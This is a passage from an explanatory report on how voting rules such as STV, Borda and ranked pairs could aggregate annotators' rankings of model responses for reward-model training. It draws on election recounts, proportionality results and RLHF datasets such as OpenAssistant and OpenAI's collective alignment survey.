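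They also report that Bradley–Terry stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even when the preferences had a consistent order. This is surprising, because with enough data Bradley–Terry should recover an order that comes from underlying utilities. Sampling noise or the training settings may have contributed. The reward model in these tests was a list of numbers, one for each alternative. The tests compare the losses cleanly, but they involve no text, no human annotators and no generalization to new responses.

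Neither loss can be adapted to STV by changing its curve, because both score one comparison at a time. Any such loss gives the same result on two profiles with the same pairwise table, but STV can elect different winners from those profiles. A loss on whole ballots might work. The proofs above concern losses that score winners or rankings, and they don't rule out a loss over numerical rewards whose minimum gives the STV winner the highest reward. Nobody appears to have published one. An and Du, who reviewed the field in February 2026, discuss losses for Copeland and Kemeny but don't appear to offer one for STV.

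## Electing several responses instead of one

STV's main purpose is to give groups of voters seats in proportion to their size, which it cannot do with a single seat. A developer who elects several responses to each prompt gets this benefit, but then has to decide what a reward model should learn from more than one winner.

### Proportionality for solid coalitions

A solid coalition is a group of annotators who all rank the same set of responses above every other response, though they may order the responses within the set differently. Proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) requires that a coalition with two quotas of votes elect at least two responses from its set, one with three quotas at least three, and so on, unless the set is too small. The philosopher Michael Dummett formulated the idea in 1984. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) recounts that Tideman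 later named it and sketched a proof that STV satisfies it.

On the 55 ballots counted earlier, with three seats and a quota of 14, PSC makes three demands:

- 18 annotators rank A above everything else, so A must win a seat.
- 16 annotators rank B and E above the rest, in one order or the other, so B or E must win.
- 37 annotators rank B, C, D and E above A. That is more than two quotas, so at least two of the four must win.

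Five of the ten possible sets of three responses meet all these demands, including the set elected by STV (A, B and D). The three responses with the highest Borda scores are D, E and C, which leaves A's 18 supporters unrepresented.

The proof for STV uses the quota of 14 votes. While any of B, C, D and E is still in the running, the 37 ballots cannot move to A. Suppose eliminations reduced the four to two, with neither yet elected. Those two would hold at least 37 votes between them, so at least one would have a quota and win. A winner keeps only 14 votes and passes on the rest, so the other response would then have at least 23 of the coalition's votes and win too. Other responses can't fill all the seats first, because three winners hold 42 votes and a coalition still short of a seat has at least 14 more. That would take 56 ballots, more than were cast.

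Borda scoring does not use up votes this way, so the 37 annotators who rank A last lower its score no matter how many of their own favourites have already won. A majority can therefore fill every seat.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the quota. Some authors divide the ballots by the number of seats, which gives 18.33 here. A's supporters would then fall just short, and the three Borda winners would pass. *The Expanding Approvals Rule* (2017) gives two reasons to prefer the smaller quota that Ireland uses. The smaller quota ensures that a candidate ranked first by more than half the voters wins when there is one seat, and it gives a slight majority of voters a slight majority of seats when there are several.

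Real coalitions will rarely be perfectly solid. If all 37 annotators moved A up one place, above their least favourite of the other four, PSC would no longer protect the set. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) proves that STV would still elect at least one of the four. In general, a coalition loses at most one seat for each outside response that breaks up its agreement.

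Pairwise comparisons aren't always enough to tell which responses satisfy PSC, just as they aren't always enough to tell which response wins under STV. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two populations of users ranking six language models, *a* to *f*. In the first, 60 percent rank them in alphabetical order and 40 percent in reverse. In the second, the rankings are more varied and everyone puts *f* fourth. The pairwise results are identical, so a Bradley–Terry model puts *a*, *b* and *c* on top both times. These three include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40 percent of users like least. The paper also proves that even exact rankings of every set of *k* candidates aren't always enough to check whether *k* winners satisfy PSC.

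### One winner for each prompt

If only one response can win each prompt, groups of annotators could still take turns winning across prompts. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) gives an example in which half the annotators always prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. With 12 annotators, the groups have six, four and two members. Choosing the response with the most first places would pick the concise one every time.

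Single-seat STV does no better. It eliminates the cautious response first, and even if both of its votes go to the detailed response, the final round is a 6–6 tie. The Irish tie-breaking rule then favours the concise response because it had more first preferences. Each count is independent of earlier ones, so annotators whose preferred responses lost the last hundred counts have no extra influence on the next. A proportional choice over 12 prompts would include six concise responses, four detailed and two cautious.

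Hazon and colleagues adapt PSC to such sequences. If a quarter of the annotators form a solid coalition on every one of 12 prompts, a response from their favoured set should win at least three times. The set can contain different responses on each prompt, and nobody has to label responses as concise or detailed. If the coalition is solid on only eight of the prompts, it is entitled to two wins. Whether a rule can always meet these requirements depends on which coalitions it protects and whether their favoured sets can vary in size from prompt to prompt.

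| Coalitions protected | Size of favoured set | Information needed to guarantee PSC |
|---|---|---|
| Solid on every prompt | Fixed | Rankings up to the current prompt |
| Solid on every prompt | Varies | Rankings up to the current prompt |
| Solid on some prompts | Fixed | All rankings in advance |
| Solid on some prompts | Varies | No rule can always guarantee it |

The rule for the first two rows gives each coalition a priority equal to its size divided by one more than its number of wins so far. If only first choices count, the three groups start with priorities of 6, 4 and 2. The concise group wins the first prompt and drops to 3, so the detailed group wins the second. After six prompts, the concise group has won three times, the detailed group twice and the cautious group once. The full rule also includes coalitions that favour larger sets, and it becomes slow when those sets vary in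 size.

Protecting coalitions that are solid on only some prompts is harder, because early choices can use up wins that a later coalition needs. Suppose 16 annotators form eight pairs and there are eight prompts. The members of each pair favour the same two responses but disagree about which is better, and each pair is entitled to one win. After four prompts, four pairs have had their win, but in each pair only one member's first choice was selected. On the remaining four prompts, everyone in those four pairs ranks the same response first. The four annotators whose first choices were not selected earlier are a quarter of the total and now agree on four prompts, so they are entitled to a win of their own. But the other four pairs are still entitled to one win each, which would take all four remaining prompts. A developer with all the rankings in advance could have chosen the earlier winners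 differently.

Sometimes the only missing information is the number of prompts. Suppose four annotators have different favourites but the same second choice. With two prompts, at least two annotators will never get their favourite. Two annotators are half the panel, and they agree on the second choice, so it should win once. With four prompts, each annotator has a claim to one win for their favourite, which leaves no room for the second choice. A rule that ignores the number of prompts makes the same first two choices in both cases, so it must fail in one of them. Hazon and colleagues prove that knowing the number is enough to protect groups like these, whose members share at least one acceptable response on every prompt.

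Those rules need the same people to rank every prompt, which would be exhausting on a large dataset. Taking turns avoids this, because one annotator picks a favourite on each prompt and the others don't have to read anything. Hazon and colleagues prove that no group then falls short of its proportional claim by more than a quarter of the number of annotators, however each person decides what counts as acceptable. With 40 annotators, that is at most ten prompts, out of possibly tens of thousands. But a response can win because one person likes it, even if everyone else ranks it last.

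Ordinary preference data, with one annotator for each prompt, already resembles this procedure. If the annotators share the work evenly, each group's preferences appear in the data in roughly the right proportion, but training does not preserve these proportions.

### Several winners and one score

The simplest way to use several elected responses is to give them equal rewards. Under the formula for the trained model given earlier, equal rewards don't change the odds between two responses. If a concise answer and a cautious one are both elected, and the original model writes the concise one nine times as often, the trained model will too. The number of annotators who prefer the cautious answer therefore doesn't affect how often the trained model writes it.

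A developer could instead select one elected response per prompt, in proportion to the groups' sizes, and train the reward model to predict the choice. If the groups preferring concise, detailed and cautious responses have shares of a half, a third and a sixth, the fitted reward for a concise response would be 0.41 points higher than for a detailed one and 1.10 higher than for a cautious one. If the original model writes all three equally often, training it against these rewards with τ at 0.2 would make 88 percent of its responses concise, 12 percent detailed and 0.4 percent cautious. Its responses would match the groups' shares only with τ at 1. Proportional labels can therefore produce a model that almost never writes what the smallest group prefers.

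One way around this is to skip the reward model. Hazon and colleagues mention using the selected responses as targets for further training, and a language model that learned to imitate them would tend to reproduce their proportions. Another way is to train several reward models. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports that learning rewards separately for different kinds of preference raised accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 percent and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The setting was controlled and noise-free, so real annotators would probably be harder to separate.

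*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each annotator a personal reward function, which is a weighted mix of a few shared ones. These functions can serve as jury members. Each can rank any set of responses, so a developer could run an STV count on a jury's rankings without recruiting anyone new. The approach requires knowing which annotator made each judgment.

Training a separate reward model for each annotator is impractical when there are many, so Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study whether a few rankings can represent a large number. In the example with concise, detailed and cautious responses, six rankings could represent the 12 annotators, with three putting the concise response first, two the detailed and one the cautious. They prove that a set of rankings satisfying a version of PSC always exists and give a fast method for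 finding one. It is not always possible to preserve the share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair, even rounded down, although their smallest counterexample involves 24 responses. Their method produces rankings of given responses, and they leave open how to turn these into reward functions that a network can learn.

### Proportional methods that start from pairs

Two other approaches seek proportionality without STV or full rankings. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim to give each response a probability close to the share of annotators who rank it first. Pairwise data don't reveal that share, but they do limit it. Anyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each rival, so the share can't exceed the response's worst pairwise result. The method sets

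probability of a response = its worst pairwise result / the sum of all the worst results.

On the 55 ballots, the worst results are 18 votes for A, 16 for B, 12 for C, 27 for D and 28 for E. A therefore gets a probability of 18 percent, although 33 percent of annotators rank it first, while E gets 28 percent, although only 11 percent rank it first. Kim and colleagues measure proportionality by α, the lowest ratio of a response's probability to its share of first places. Here α is 0.54, because A gets just over half its proportional share. The developer can calculate a minimum for α from the pairwise data alone, and on these ballots that minimum is also 0.54.

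No method can guarantee a positive α and also always choose the Condorcet winner, because always choosing E would leave the other responses with zero probability. Kim and colleagues add a setting that shifts probability towards responses with good worst-case results, which makes the method less proportional but raises its win rate. The table compares standard training with the most proportional setting.

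| Test | Standard: win rate | Standard: α | Proportional: win rate | Proportional: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film rankings | 78% | 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
| Favourite colours | 86% | 0.00 | 62% | 0.09 |
| Answers by level of expertise | 77% | 0.13 | 76% | 0.14 |
| Answers by style | 85% | 0.38 | 84% | 0.50 |

The film test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and measured how often the method's choice beat a random one. The other tests trained a small Qwen language model and compared it with the original version. Standard training in those tests was direct preference optimization, which fits the language model to preference pairs without a separate reward model. Proportionality came with a large loss on films and colours. On written answers the loss was only about a point, but the gain was small for expertise. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences for the written answers and sorted the answers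 into groups, so the results are weak evidence of how human annotators would respond.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses several weighted reward models. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models preferring one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If annotators split 70 to 30 on a pair, a single reward model has to favour one side completely, which gives a squared error of at least 0.09. Two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can match the split exactly. The paper proves that achieving an average squared error of ε requires on the order of 1/ε models, regardless of the number of annotators. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for one prompt.

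The researchers trained the reward models one after another, each on the errors left by those before it. They tried up to eight on four datasets, one of which used simulated annotators. In many cases two to four models had lower error on new prompts than any single reward model could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at around six. The developer can then train a language model on each reward and choose one of these language models at random according to their weights, let users pick one, or show several answers together.

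Calibration on pairs does not guarantee PSC. In the example from Haghtalab and colleagues, a set of reward models could match every pairwise result whether it ranked *f* first 40 percent of the time or never. The calibration paper acknowledges this limit and notes that overcoming it would require annotators to rank several responses or pick the best of them.

### Taste and correctness

Proportionality makes sense when annotators differ in taste, but it is a poor way to settle facts. Suppose five annotators each have a 70 percent chance of recognising the correct one of two answers, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right 84 percent of the time, but if the annotators take turns choosing, the selected answer will be right only 70 percent of the time. A group that consistently believes something false also has no claim to a proportional share of the responses.

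Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, explains the difference by the annotators' role. They may stand in for the designers, supply evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. A majority label suits the first role, and the second when the evidence concerns an objective fact. When the question is what a community finds offensive, the developer wants to know the share of people on each side. When annotators have authority, the choice of rule is a question of fairness. Coyne notes that majority rule is the usual default in that case, partly because people who lose one vote may win others. That justification is weak in the example of Hazon and colleagues, where the annotators who prefer detailed answers lose every time.

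Many prompts involve both kinds of disagreement. A medical answer can be wrong and also too blunt for some readers. Coyne recommends separating the questions and using a suitable method for each. A developer could ask annotators to identify factual errors, remove responses that a majority considers wrong, and then run a proportional count on the rest. The first step could also remove harmful responses, which matters because PSC protects any sufficiently large coalition, whatever it wants. For highly contested or sensitive topics, the calibration paper suggests that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the spread of opinion.

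The two kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart with a small panel. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of disagreement over hateful and offensive posts, had three annotators per post and could not tell whether a 2–1 split reflected different standards or one person's misreading. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators may give an answer without having any preference, in which case a proportional rule would represent noise. Records of each annotator's choices across many prompts would help, because someone who chooses the shorter answer on 90 of 100 prompts is probably not doing so by accident. But a shared misconception can produce choices as consistent as those from a shared taste, so the developer would still need to check the facts separately.

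## What ballots from public elections show

Most of the ballots counted so far are constructed examples that make the rules disagree. Public elections can be used to check how typical those examples are, because some election offices publish every ranking voters cast, and researchers have recounted those rankings under other rules.

### How often the winner changes

Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, recounted 521 single-winner elections, 452 of them political and 69 from trade unions and similar organisations. The table shows how often two rules produced the same winner.

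| Rules compared | Political | Unions and similar | All 521 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STV and Condorcet winner | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| STV and Borda | 95.1% | 84.1% | 93.7% |
| Borda and Condorcet winner | 95.6% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| STV and plurality | 93.1% | 79.7% | 91.4% |

The rows for the Condorcet winner leave out the 1 percent of elections that had none.

STV and Borda picked different winners in about one election in 16. STV missed the Condorcet winner in about one in 60, less often than Borda did, even though STV eliminated the Condorcet winner first on the 55 ballots. Ranked pairs always elects the Condorcet winner, so it would have picked the same winner as STV almost every time. In the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which covers about 4,000 elections, STV and Condorcet methods also nearly always elect the same winner.

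Some of Borda's failures to elect the Condorcet winner come from incomplete ballots. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, tried several ways of scoring these ballots on 421 American elections. Borda missed the Condorcet winner in 3.1 percent of elections when unranked candidates shared the leftover points, 4.8 percent when they got nothing, and 5.5 percent when a short ballot also gave its first choice fewer points. Having annotators rank every response would remove this source of error.

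STV's record of electing the Condorcet winner also benefits from elections in which one candidate has more than half the first preferences, since that candidate is the Condorcet winner and wins under STV. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) studied 182 elections with no first-round majority. All but one had a Condorcet winner, and STV failed to elect the Condorcet winner twice (1.1 percent), in Burlington, Vermont, in 2009 and in Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022.

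In Alaska, Mary Peltola had 75,799 first preferences, Sarah Palin 58,974 and Nick Begich 53,810. Begich was eliminated first, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,277 to 86,044. Yet the ballots show that, head to head, Begich would have beaten Palin by 101,229 to 63,621 and Peltola by 93,052 to 79,558. Like response E on the 55 ballots, he had broad support but too few first places. All five Borda versions that Fox and Bruyns tested elect him.

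Borda can err in the other direction. In a 2022 race for Alaska's state legislature, Sarah Vance had 52 percent of first preferences, but Borda with shared leftover points would have elected Louis Flora, because most supporters of the other two candidates ranked Vance last or left her off their ballots. That version of Borda failed to elect the majority's choice in only one of the 228 elections where someone had a majority of first preferences.

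The counting methods disagree mostly in close contests. In the American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election, with 13,318 voters, STV elected James Bray, who also beat every other candidate head-to-head, with 51 percent in the closest comparison. Borda would have elected a rival who scored 0.24 percent higher and appeared on 204 more ballots, and neither result is clearly a mistake.

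### How often extra support could hurt

An election has a monotonicity failure if a winner could have lost by moving up on some ballots. In *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, McCune and Graham-Squire (2023) wrote programs to search for such ballots in 1,079 Scottish elections, nearly all with several seats. They also looked for three related problems.

| What could happen | Elections | Share |
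|---|---|---|
| A winner loses by moving up | 23 | 2.1% |
| A loser wins by moving down | 17 | 1.6% |
| A loser wins if some voters who prefer it stay at home | 39 | 3.6% |
| A winner loses its seat when the number of seats rises | 9 | 0.9% |

At least one of these problems occurred in 62 elections (5.7 percent). The search can miss cases, although McCune and Graham-Squire believe they found nearly all of them. In one ward in Moray, one candidate would have won an election for a single seat but not an election for three, as happened to C on the 55 ballots. Among the 182 American elections, Graham-Squire and McCune describe three where a winner could have lost if some voters had ranked them higher, and two where a loser could have won if some voters had ranked them lower.

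A 2017 by-election in Perth shows how such a failure arises. With three candidates left, Leitch had 1,883 votes, Coates 1,762 and Barrett 1,733. Barrett was eliminated by 29 votes and Coates won. If 151 people who had voted only for Leitch had put Coates first and Leitch second, Leitch would have been eliminated instead, and Barrett would have beaten Coates. On the actual ballots, Barrett would also have beaten either of the other two head to head, so Barrett was another compromise candidate eliminated too early.

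These rates count elections in which some change to the ballots could have produced a failure. They don't show how often a real change did. Fox and Bruyns point out that voters change their minds during campaigns, so gaining support may have made a candidate lose without anyone noticing.

Failures are much more common when three candidates are all strong. McCune and Graham-Squire cite theoretical estimates between 10 and 51 percent for contests where each has over a quarter of the first preferences. With three candidates, a winner can lose by moving up in some rankings only if each candidate has at least a quarter of the first preferences. This cannot happen when five annotators rank three responses, because each response would need at least two first places, or six in all.

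### Whether the order of the papers decides seats

Evidence on Ireland's multi-seat elections is more limited. Calia and colleagues included some Irish ballots among 27 multi-seat elections, but they simplified the count by eliminating candidates until only the winners were left, without transferring any surplus votes. Borda filled 92 percent of the seats with the same candidates as this count, which is only weak evidence of how closely Borda would match full STV.

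Irish counts transfer the last-filed papers from a winner's pile, which introduces an element of chance that *Chance in preferential voting systems* (1984) called the system's most significant drawback. In 2002, three constituencies (Dublin North, Dublin West and Meath) counted votes by computer and published the full ballots in the order of the official count. Wichmann reports in *Changing the Irish STV Rules* that none of the three results depended on that order. Recounts by Meek's method, in *Other STV elections (Meek STV version) Eire2002 Dublin North* and companion pages for Dublin West and Meath, elect the same 12 people as the official counts.

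*Tolerable chance or undesirable arbitrariness?* (2011) simulates elections with the same 150,000 or so ballots and is more critical of random selection. It concludes that random selection could change which members are elected. Three constituencies are too few to show how often that would happen in practice.

To get more cases, Wichmann generated artificial ballots from the published results of the 1992 and 1997 elections. The ballots produced 246 counts for 993 seats. The Irish rules and Meek's method disagreed on 18 seats, or 1.8 percent, in 17 counts. In eight of those 17 counts, rearranging the ballot papers changed the result under the Irish rules, and Wichmann could not rule out such a change in two more.

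Wichmann deliberately arranged the papers to favour Meek's winner, which a random shuffle might rarely do, and tested only the counts where the two methods disagreed. The result of eight counts in 246 is therefore not an estimate of the chance that paper order decides an election. The artificial ballots also did not reproduce how often real voters paired particular candidates as their first two choices, and those pairings affect where transfers go.

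The 2002 ballots also show that the Irish rules use little of each ranking. Voters in Dublin North ranked an average of 4.98 candidates. The Irish rules used an average of 1.34 of those preferences, and Meek's method would have used 2.12.

With a small panel, paper order can matter even in a tiny count. Cochran, in *Analysis of the Ballot Shuffling Attack on Irish ballot counting*, gives an example with five ballots and three seats:

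| Ballots | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | B | D |
| 1 | B | C | D |

The quota is two. A wins and passes two ballots to B. B then has three ballots and passes one on. If both of the ballots transferred from A name the same candidate third, either C or D, that candidate takes the last seat. If they differ, the officer draws lots. With a random ballot order, C and D therefore have equal chances, although three of the five voters prefer C. Sharing B's surplus across all its ballots at their current values would give C two thirds of a vote and D one third.

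Cochran suggests either using fractional transfers or counting many shuffles and reporting how often each candidate wins.

### How annotators differ from voters

Across 430 of the elections that Calia and colleagues examined, 42 percent of voters ranked only one candidate, and only 26 percent filled in the whole ballot. If everyone ranked a single candidate, every rule would choose the same winner, so short ballots probably make the rules agree more often. Annotators normally rank every response they see, which should make the rules more likely to disagree.

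Small panels also produce more close results. The median Scottish election had 4,790 voters, and ties are rare among thousands of ballots. The smaller electorates in the union data may partly explain why STV and Borda disagreed in 16 percent of those elections, three times the rate in political elections. Online polls differ even more from public elections. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in 99.6 percent of 538 American elections and 98.7 percent of 1,070 Scottish ones, but in only 73.6 percent of 22,309 polls on a free voting website. Ties in small groups probably explain some of that gap.

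The rules usually agree mainly because there is a Condorcet winner. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), agreement falls sharply when there is none. The rules then tend to split into two groups, one with STV and plurality and the other with Borda and Copeland.

Random ballots give a sense of how panel size alone affects the results. If five annotators rank three responses at random, STV misses a Condorcet winner on 2.3 percent of prompts. Borda picks a different winner from STV on 5.4 percent, and the STV winner ties for the top Borda score on another 15 percent. A panel this small therefore produces more ties than outright disagreements. The rules could differ more often if annotators ranked more responses.

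Candidates in public elections also differ from the responses annotators rank. Parties choose their candidates, while a developer often samples responses from a single model, so the responses are more alike in quality and more likely to repeat one another. The closest political parallel is Scotland. *Studying RCV methods with real election data* notes that one party often has several candidates on the ballot there. Calia and colleagues checked 444 elections for losing candidates whose removal would change the winner. They found 29 under plurality, eight under Borda and five under STV.

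Rankings of AI-written text look much more sensitive than election ballots. In Delemazure's data, removing one of two statements that four out of five people ranked together could change the STV outcome in 15 percent of cases. His test also removes winners, so the measures are not the same, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that election rates understate the problem for model responses.

Political parties make the counting rules more likely to disagree. In Alaska, two Republicans competed for many of the same voters against one Democrat, and the compromise candidate was eliminated first. Annotators who judge accuracy or clarity have less reason to split into factions, so their rankings should vary around a common order, and the rules usually agree on such rankings. Prompts about politics or taste could still divide annotators much as an election divides voters.

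Even a small panel can produce consistent results across counting rules. Calia and colleagues recounted 77 sets of ballots from baseball writers' award votes, and all the rules agreed on 72. In the 2016 vote for the American League's best pitcher, Justin Verlander received 14 of the 30 first-place votes, six more than anyone else. But the other 16 writers all ranked Rick Porcello above him, so Porcello wins by 16 to 14 under pairwise majority, and he also wins under STV and Borda. The agreement may be higher than usual because the writers' names are published, which Calia and colleagues think encourages them to follow a consensus.

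If the overall election rate applied to model responses, STV and Borda would choose different winners on about 2,000 of InstructGPT's 33,000 training prompts. A developer who trains on full rankings would see more differences, because the two methods can also order the losers differently, which these studies rarely compare.

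## Experiments and project practice with ranked responses

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected conversations for training open chatbots, used a voting rule to merge its annotators' rankings before training a reward model. More than 13,500 people wrote prompts, wrote replies in the role of the assistant, and ranked one another's replies (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*).

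### Ranked pairs in OpenAssistant

The project required three rankings of each set of replies and merged them using the ranked pairs method, which locks in the strongest preferences first and skips any that would create a cycle.

In an example from Kilcher and colleagues, two annotators rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A to C and B to C, so the software locks in those two preferences first. It then locks in A over B, which has two votes, and the merged ranking is A, B, C.

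The project trained its reward model on every pair in the merged ranking, using the InstructGPT loss. InstructGPT's pairs came from each annotator's own ranking. With that method, the three ballots would yield nine comparisons, including one that favours B over A, and A's reward would end up about 0.69 points above B's. The merged ranking yields only three comparisons, none of which favours B over A, so A's lead would be larger.

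The choice of ranked pairs may have made little difference. The settings that Kilcher and colleagues list allow at most two replies to any message, and with two replies every rule in this comparison is a majority vote. The project changed its settings during collection, so some earlier sets of replies may have been larger.

STV would have suited three annotators poorly. Either two of them share a first choice, which then has a majority, or all three differ and a random draw decides which response to eliminate. If first choices among four responses were random, all three annotators would differ on 38 percent of prompts. Suppose the ballots are: A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. Ranked pairs elects A, which beats each rival by two votes to one, but STV elects B if the draw eliminates A.

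Kilcher and colleagues did not try other ways of merging the rankings, so their results can't show whether ranked pairs helped. Reinforcement learning improved their models on some benchmarks and not on others. They suspect this was partly because people had written the ranked replies. InstructGPT's annotators, by contrast, ranked text from the kind of model OpenAI was training.

Reward models now learn from much larger collections. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes training on millions of human judgments. Pairs are the convenient format at that scale. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 collection has no rankings to merge.

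### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI also collected full rankings for *Collective alignment* (2025), though for a different purpose. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer depends on a person's values, and ranked four responses to each prompt. Models wrote the responses, mostly to represent different opinions about how to answer.

OpenAI used the rankings to check its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. A reasoning model read the Spec and ranked the same four responses, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and reasoning models proposed changes to the Spec in response, and OpenAI adopted some of them after an internal review. OpenAI does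 not describe training a reward model on the rankings.

The participants also rated possible features of a response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add features of their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned these into rubrics, or scoring guides, for 986 prompts. In the fuller version, each feature that a response has contributes

mean rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4),

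and the total is divided by the highest achievable score. A feature that 16 people rate at 6 on average contributes 12 points before that division, and one that a single person wrote and rated at 6 contributes 6.

Because the method averages ratings, strong feelings count for more than they would in a ranking. If eight people want a feature and rate it at 2, while two rate it at −10, the average is −0.4 and a response loses points for having it. Pairwise majority would follow the eight's preference. A shorter version of the rubrics keeps up to four highly rated features that don't conflict, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

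Rubrics, unlike voting rules, can score responses that nobody has ranked. To test this, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank three responses to each of a set of prompts drawn from a pool of 140. One was the response that the crowd had ranked highest in the original survey, and the other two were new versions of it written by a language model. A given person preferred the response with the higher rubric score a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 percent of pairs.

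That combined ranking came from averaging each response's position across annotators. When the rankings are complete and have no ties, this gives the same order as the Borda score, since each place lower on a ballot means one fewer Borda point. OpenAI's researchers thus used Borda, without calling it that, as the standard for what the crowd wanted.

### Counting one of the survey's prompts

OpenAI published the individual rankings, so anyone can recount them. On one prompt, a user asks whether people should stop eating beef. Response A lists environmental, health and ethical considerations and calls the decision personal. B stresses freedom of choice, C defends beef as part of many cultures, and D argues that people should stop for the animals' sake. Fourteen people ranked the responses by their own preference:

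| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, then C and D tied |
| 1 | A, C, D, B |
| 4 | B, A, C, D |
| 1 | B, then C and D tied, then A |
| 1 | C, B, A, D |
| 1 | A and B tied, then C and D tied |

Under Irish rules the last ballot is invalid because it has no single first preference. Of the 13 remaining ballots, A has 7 first preferences, which is exactly the quota, so it wins on the first count. A also beats B head to head by 7 to 6. If a tie is worth half a point, A has a Borda score of 32.5 and B has 31.5. All the rules rank the responses A, B, C, D.

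The result is much less secure than the agreement suggests. If the wider population split in the same proportions, B would beat A in about a third of samples of 14 people. A different sample of annotators could therefore change the label on this prompt, whichever rule the developer used.

The wording of the question also mattered more than the counting rule. The survey asked each person to rank the responses a second time, by which would be best for the world. On that question A beat B by 8 to 3, with three people ranking them equal. Some people who personally preferred B evidently thought A was better for the world. A developer has to decide which question a reward model should learn from before choosing how to count the answers.

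Four of the 14 personal rankings and seven of the 14 rankings for the world contain a tie. Three of those seven have a tie for first place, so strict Irish rules would discard them entirely. Splitting a vote equally between tied responses would keep those rankings in the count.

### Turning the survey back into pairs

Other people have since converted the survey into training data, and two of the conversions show how much the treatment of a ranking can matter. The dataset *coval ha* splits each ranking into pairs of responses and keeps only the pairs at least two steps apart in the ranking. If A is first, B is second, and C and D are tied for third, it keeps A over C and A over D but drops A over B, B over C, and B over D.

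Dropping adjacent pairs removes many judgments that annotators may have made almost at random, but also most of the information about close contests at the top. In the personal rankings on the beef prompt, this filter would leave only two of the 13 judgments between A and B, one in each direction. A's one-vote lead would disappear, while plenty of comparisons favouring A over D would remain.

The dataset *coval world prefs* instead labels pairs by mean rank, apparently using the rankings for the world. This is equivalent to Borda except in how it handles ties. The difference in mean rank between the chosen and the rejected response ranges from 0.02 to 2.92. A loss that weights all labels equally would count a near-tie as much as an almost unanimous preference, but the dataset lists each margin, so a developer could weight the labels accordingly. It also keeps the individual rankings, which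 STV needs.

### Juries of simulated people

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Rachel Freedman compares voting rules on responses written by a language model. The voters are simulated jurors, each a personal reward function with weights for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman chose typical weights for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by hand, with two factions in each century.

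Every simulated person first answered 20 comparisons on a separate set of questions, and a program used the answers to estimate their weights. These estimates put pairs of test responses in the right order 86 to 91 percent of the time. The jurors then ranked ten responses to each of three questions. The questions were whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men, whether marriage should be a lifelong union headed by the husband, and whether the state should try people accused of witchcraft. Claude Opus 5 wrote the responses, and separate instances of it rated each response on the six concerns.

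Each jury had 30 members, either all from one century or ten from each. Freedman drew 200 juries of each kind and counted their rankings by plurality, Borda, Copeland and single-seat STV. She preferred STV because it resists near-copies. When ties allowed several STV winners, the program found them all and chose the lowest-numbered one.

The table gives the number of the response that won most often and the share of juries that chose it.

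| Question | Jury | STV | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's rights | 16th century | 6 (100%) | 6 (100%) | 6 (100%) |
| | 20th century | 8 (81%) | 8 (94%) | 8 (97%) |
| | 21st century | 3 (95%) | 3 (93%) | 3 (55%) |
| | Mixed | 6 (67%) | 8 (66%) | 8 (66%) |
| Marriage | 16th century | 4 (98%) | 4 (95%) | 4 (95%) |
| | 20th century | 6 (81%) | 6 (84%) | 6 (85%) |
| | 21st century | 9 (64%) | 9 (51%) | 1 (94%) |
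| | Mixed | 4 (41%) | 6 (80%) | 6 (70%) |
| Witchcraft | 16th century | 3 (98%) | 3 (98%) | 3 (99%) |
| | 20th century | 3 (71%) | 3 (57%) | 3 (79%) |
| | 21st century | 9 (81%) | 4 (59%) | 4 (98%) |
| | Mixed | 3 (88%) | 3 (81%) | 3 (93%) |

Plurality had the same most frequent winner as STV in every row. STV and Borda differed in four of the 12.

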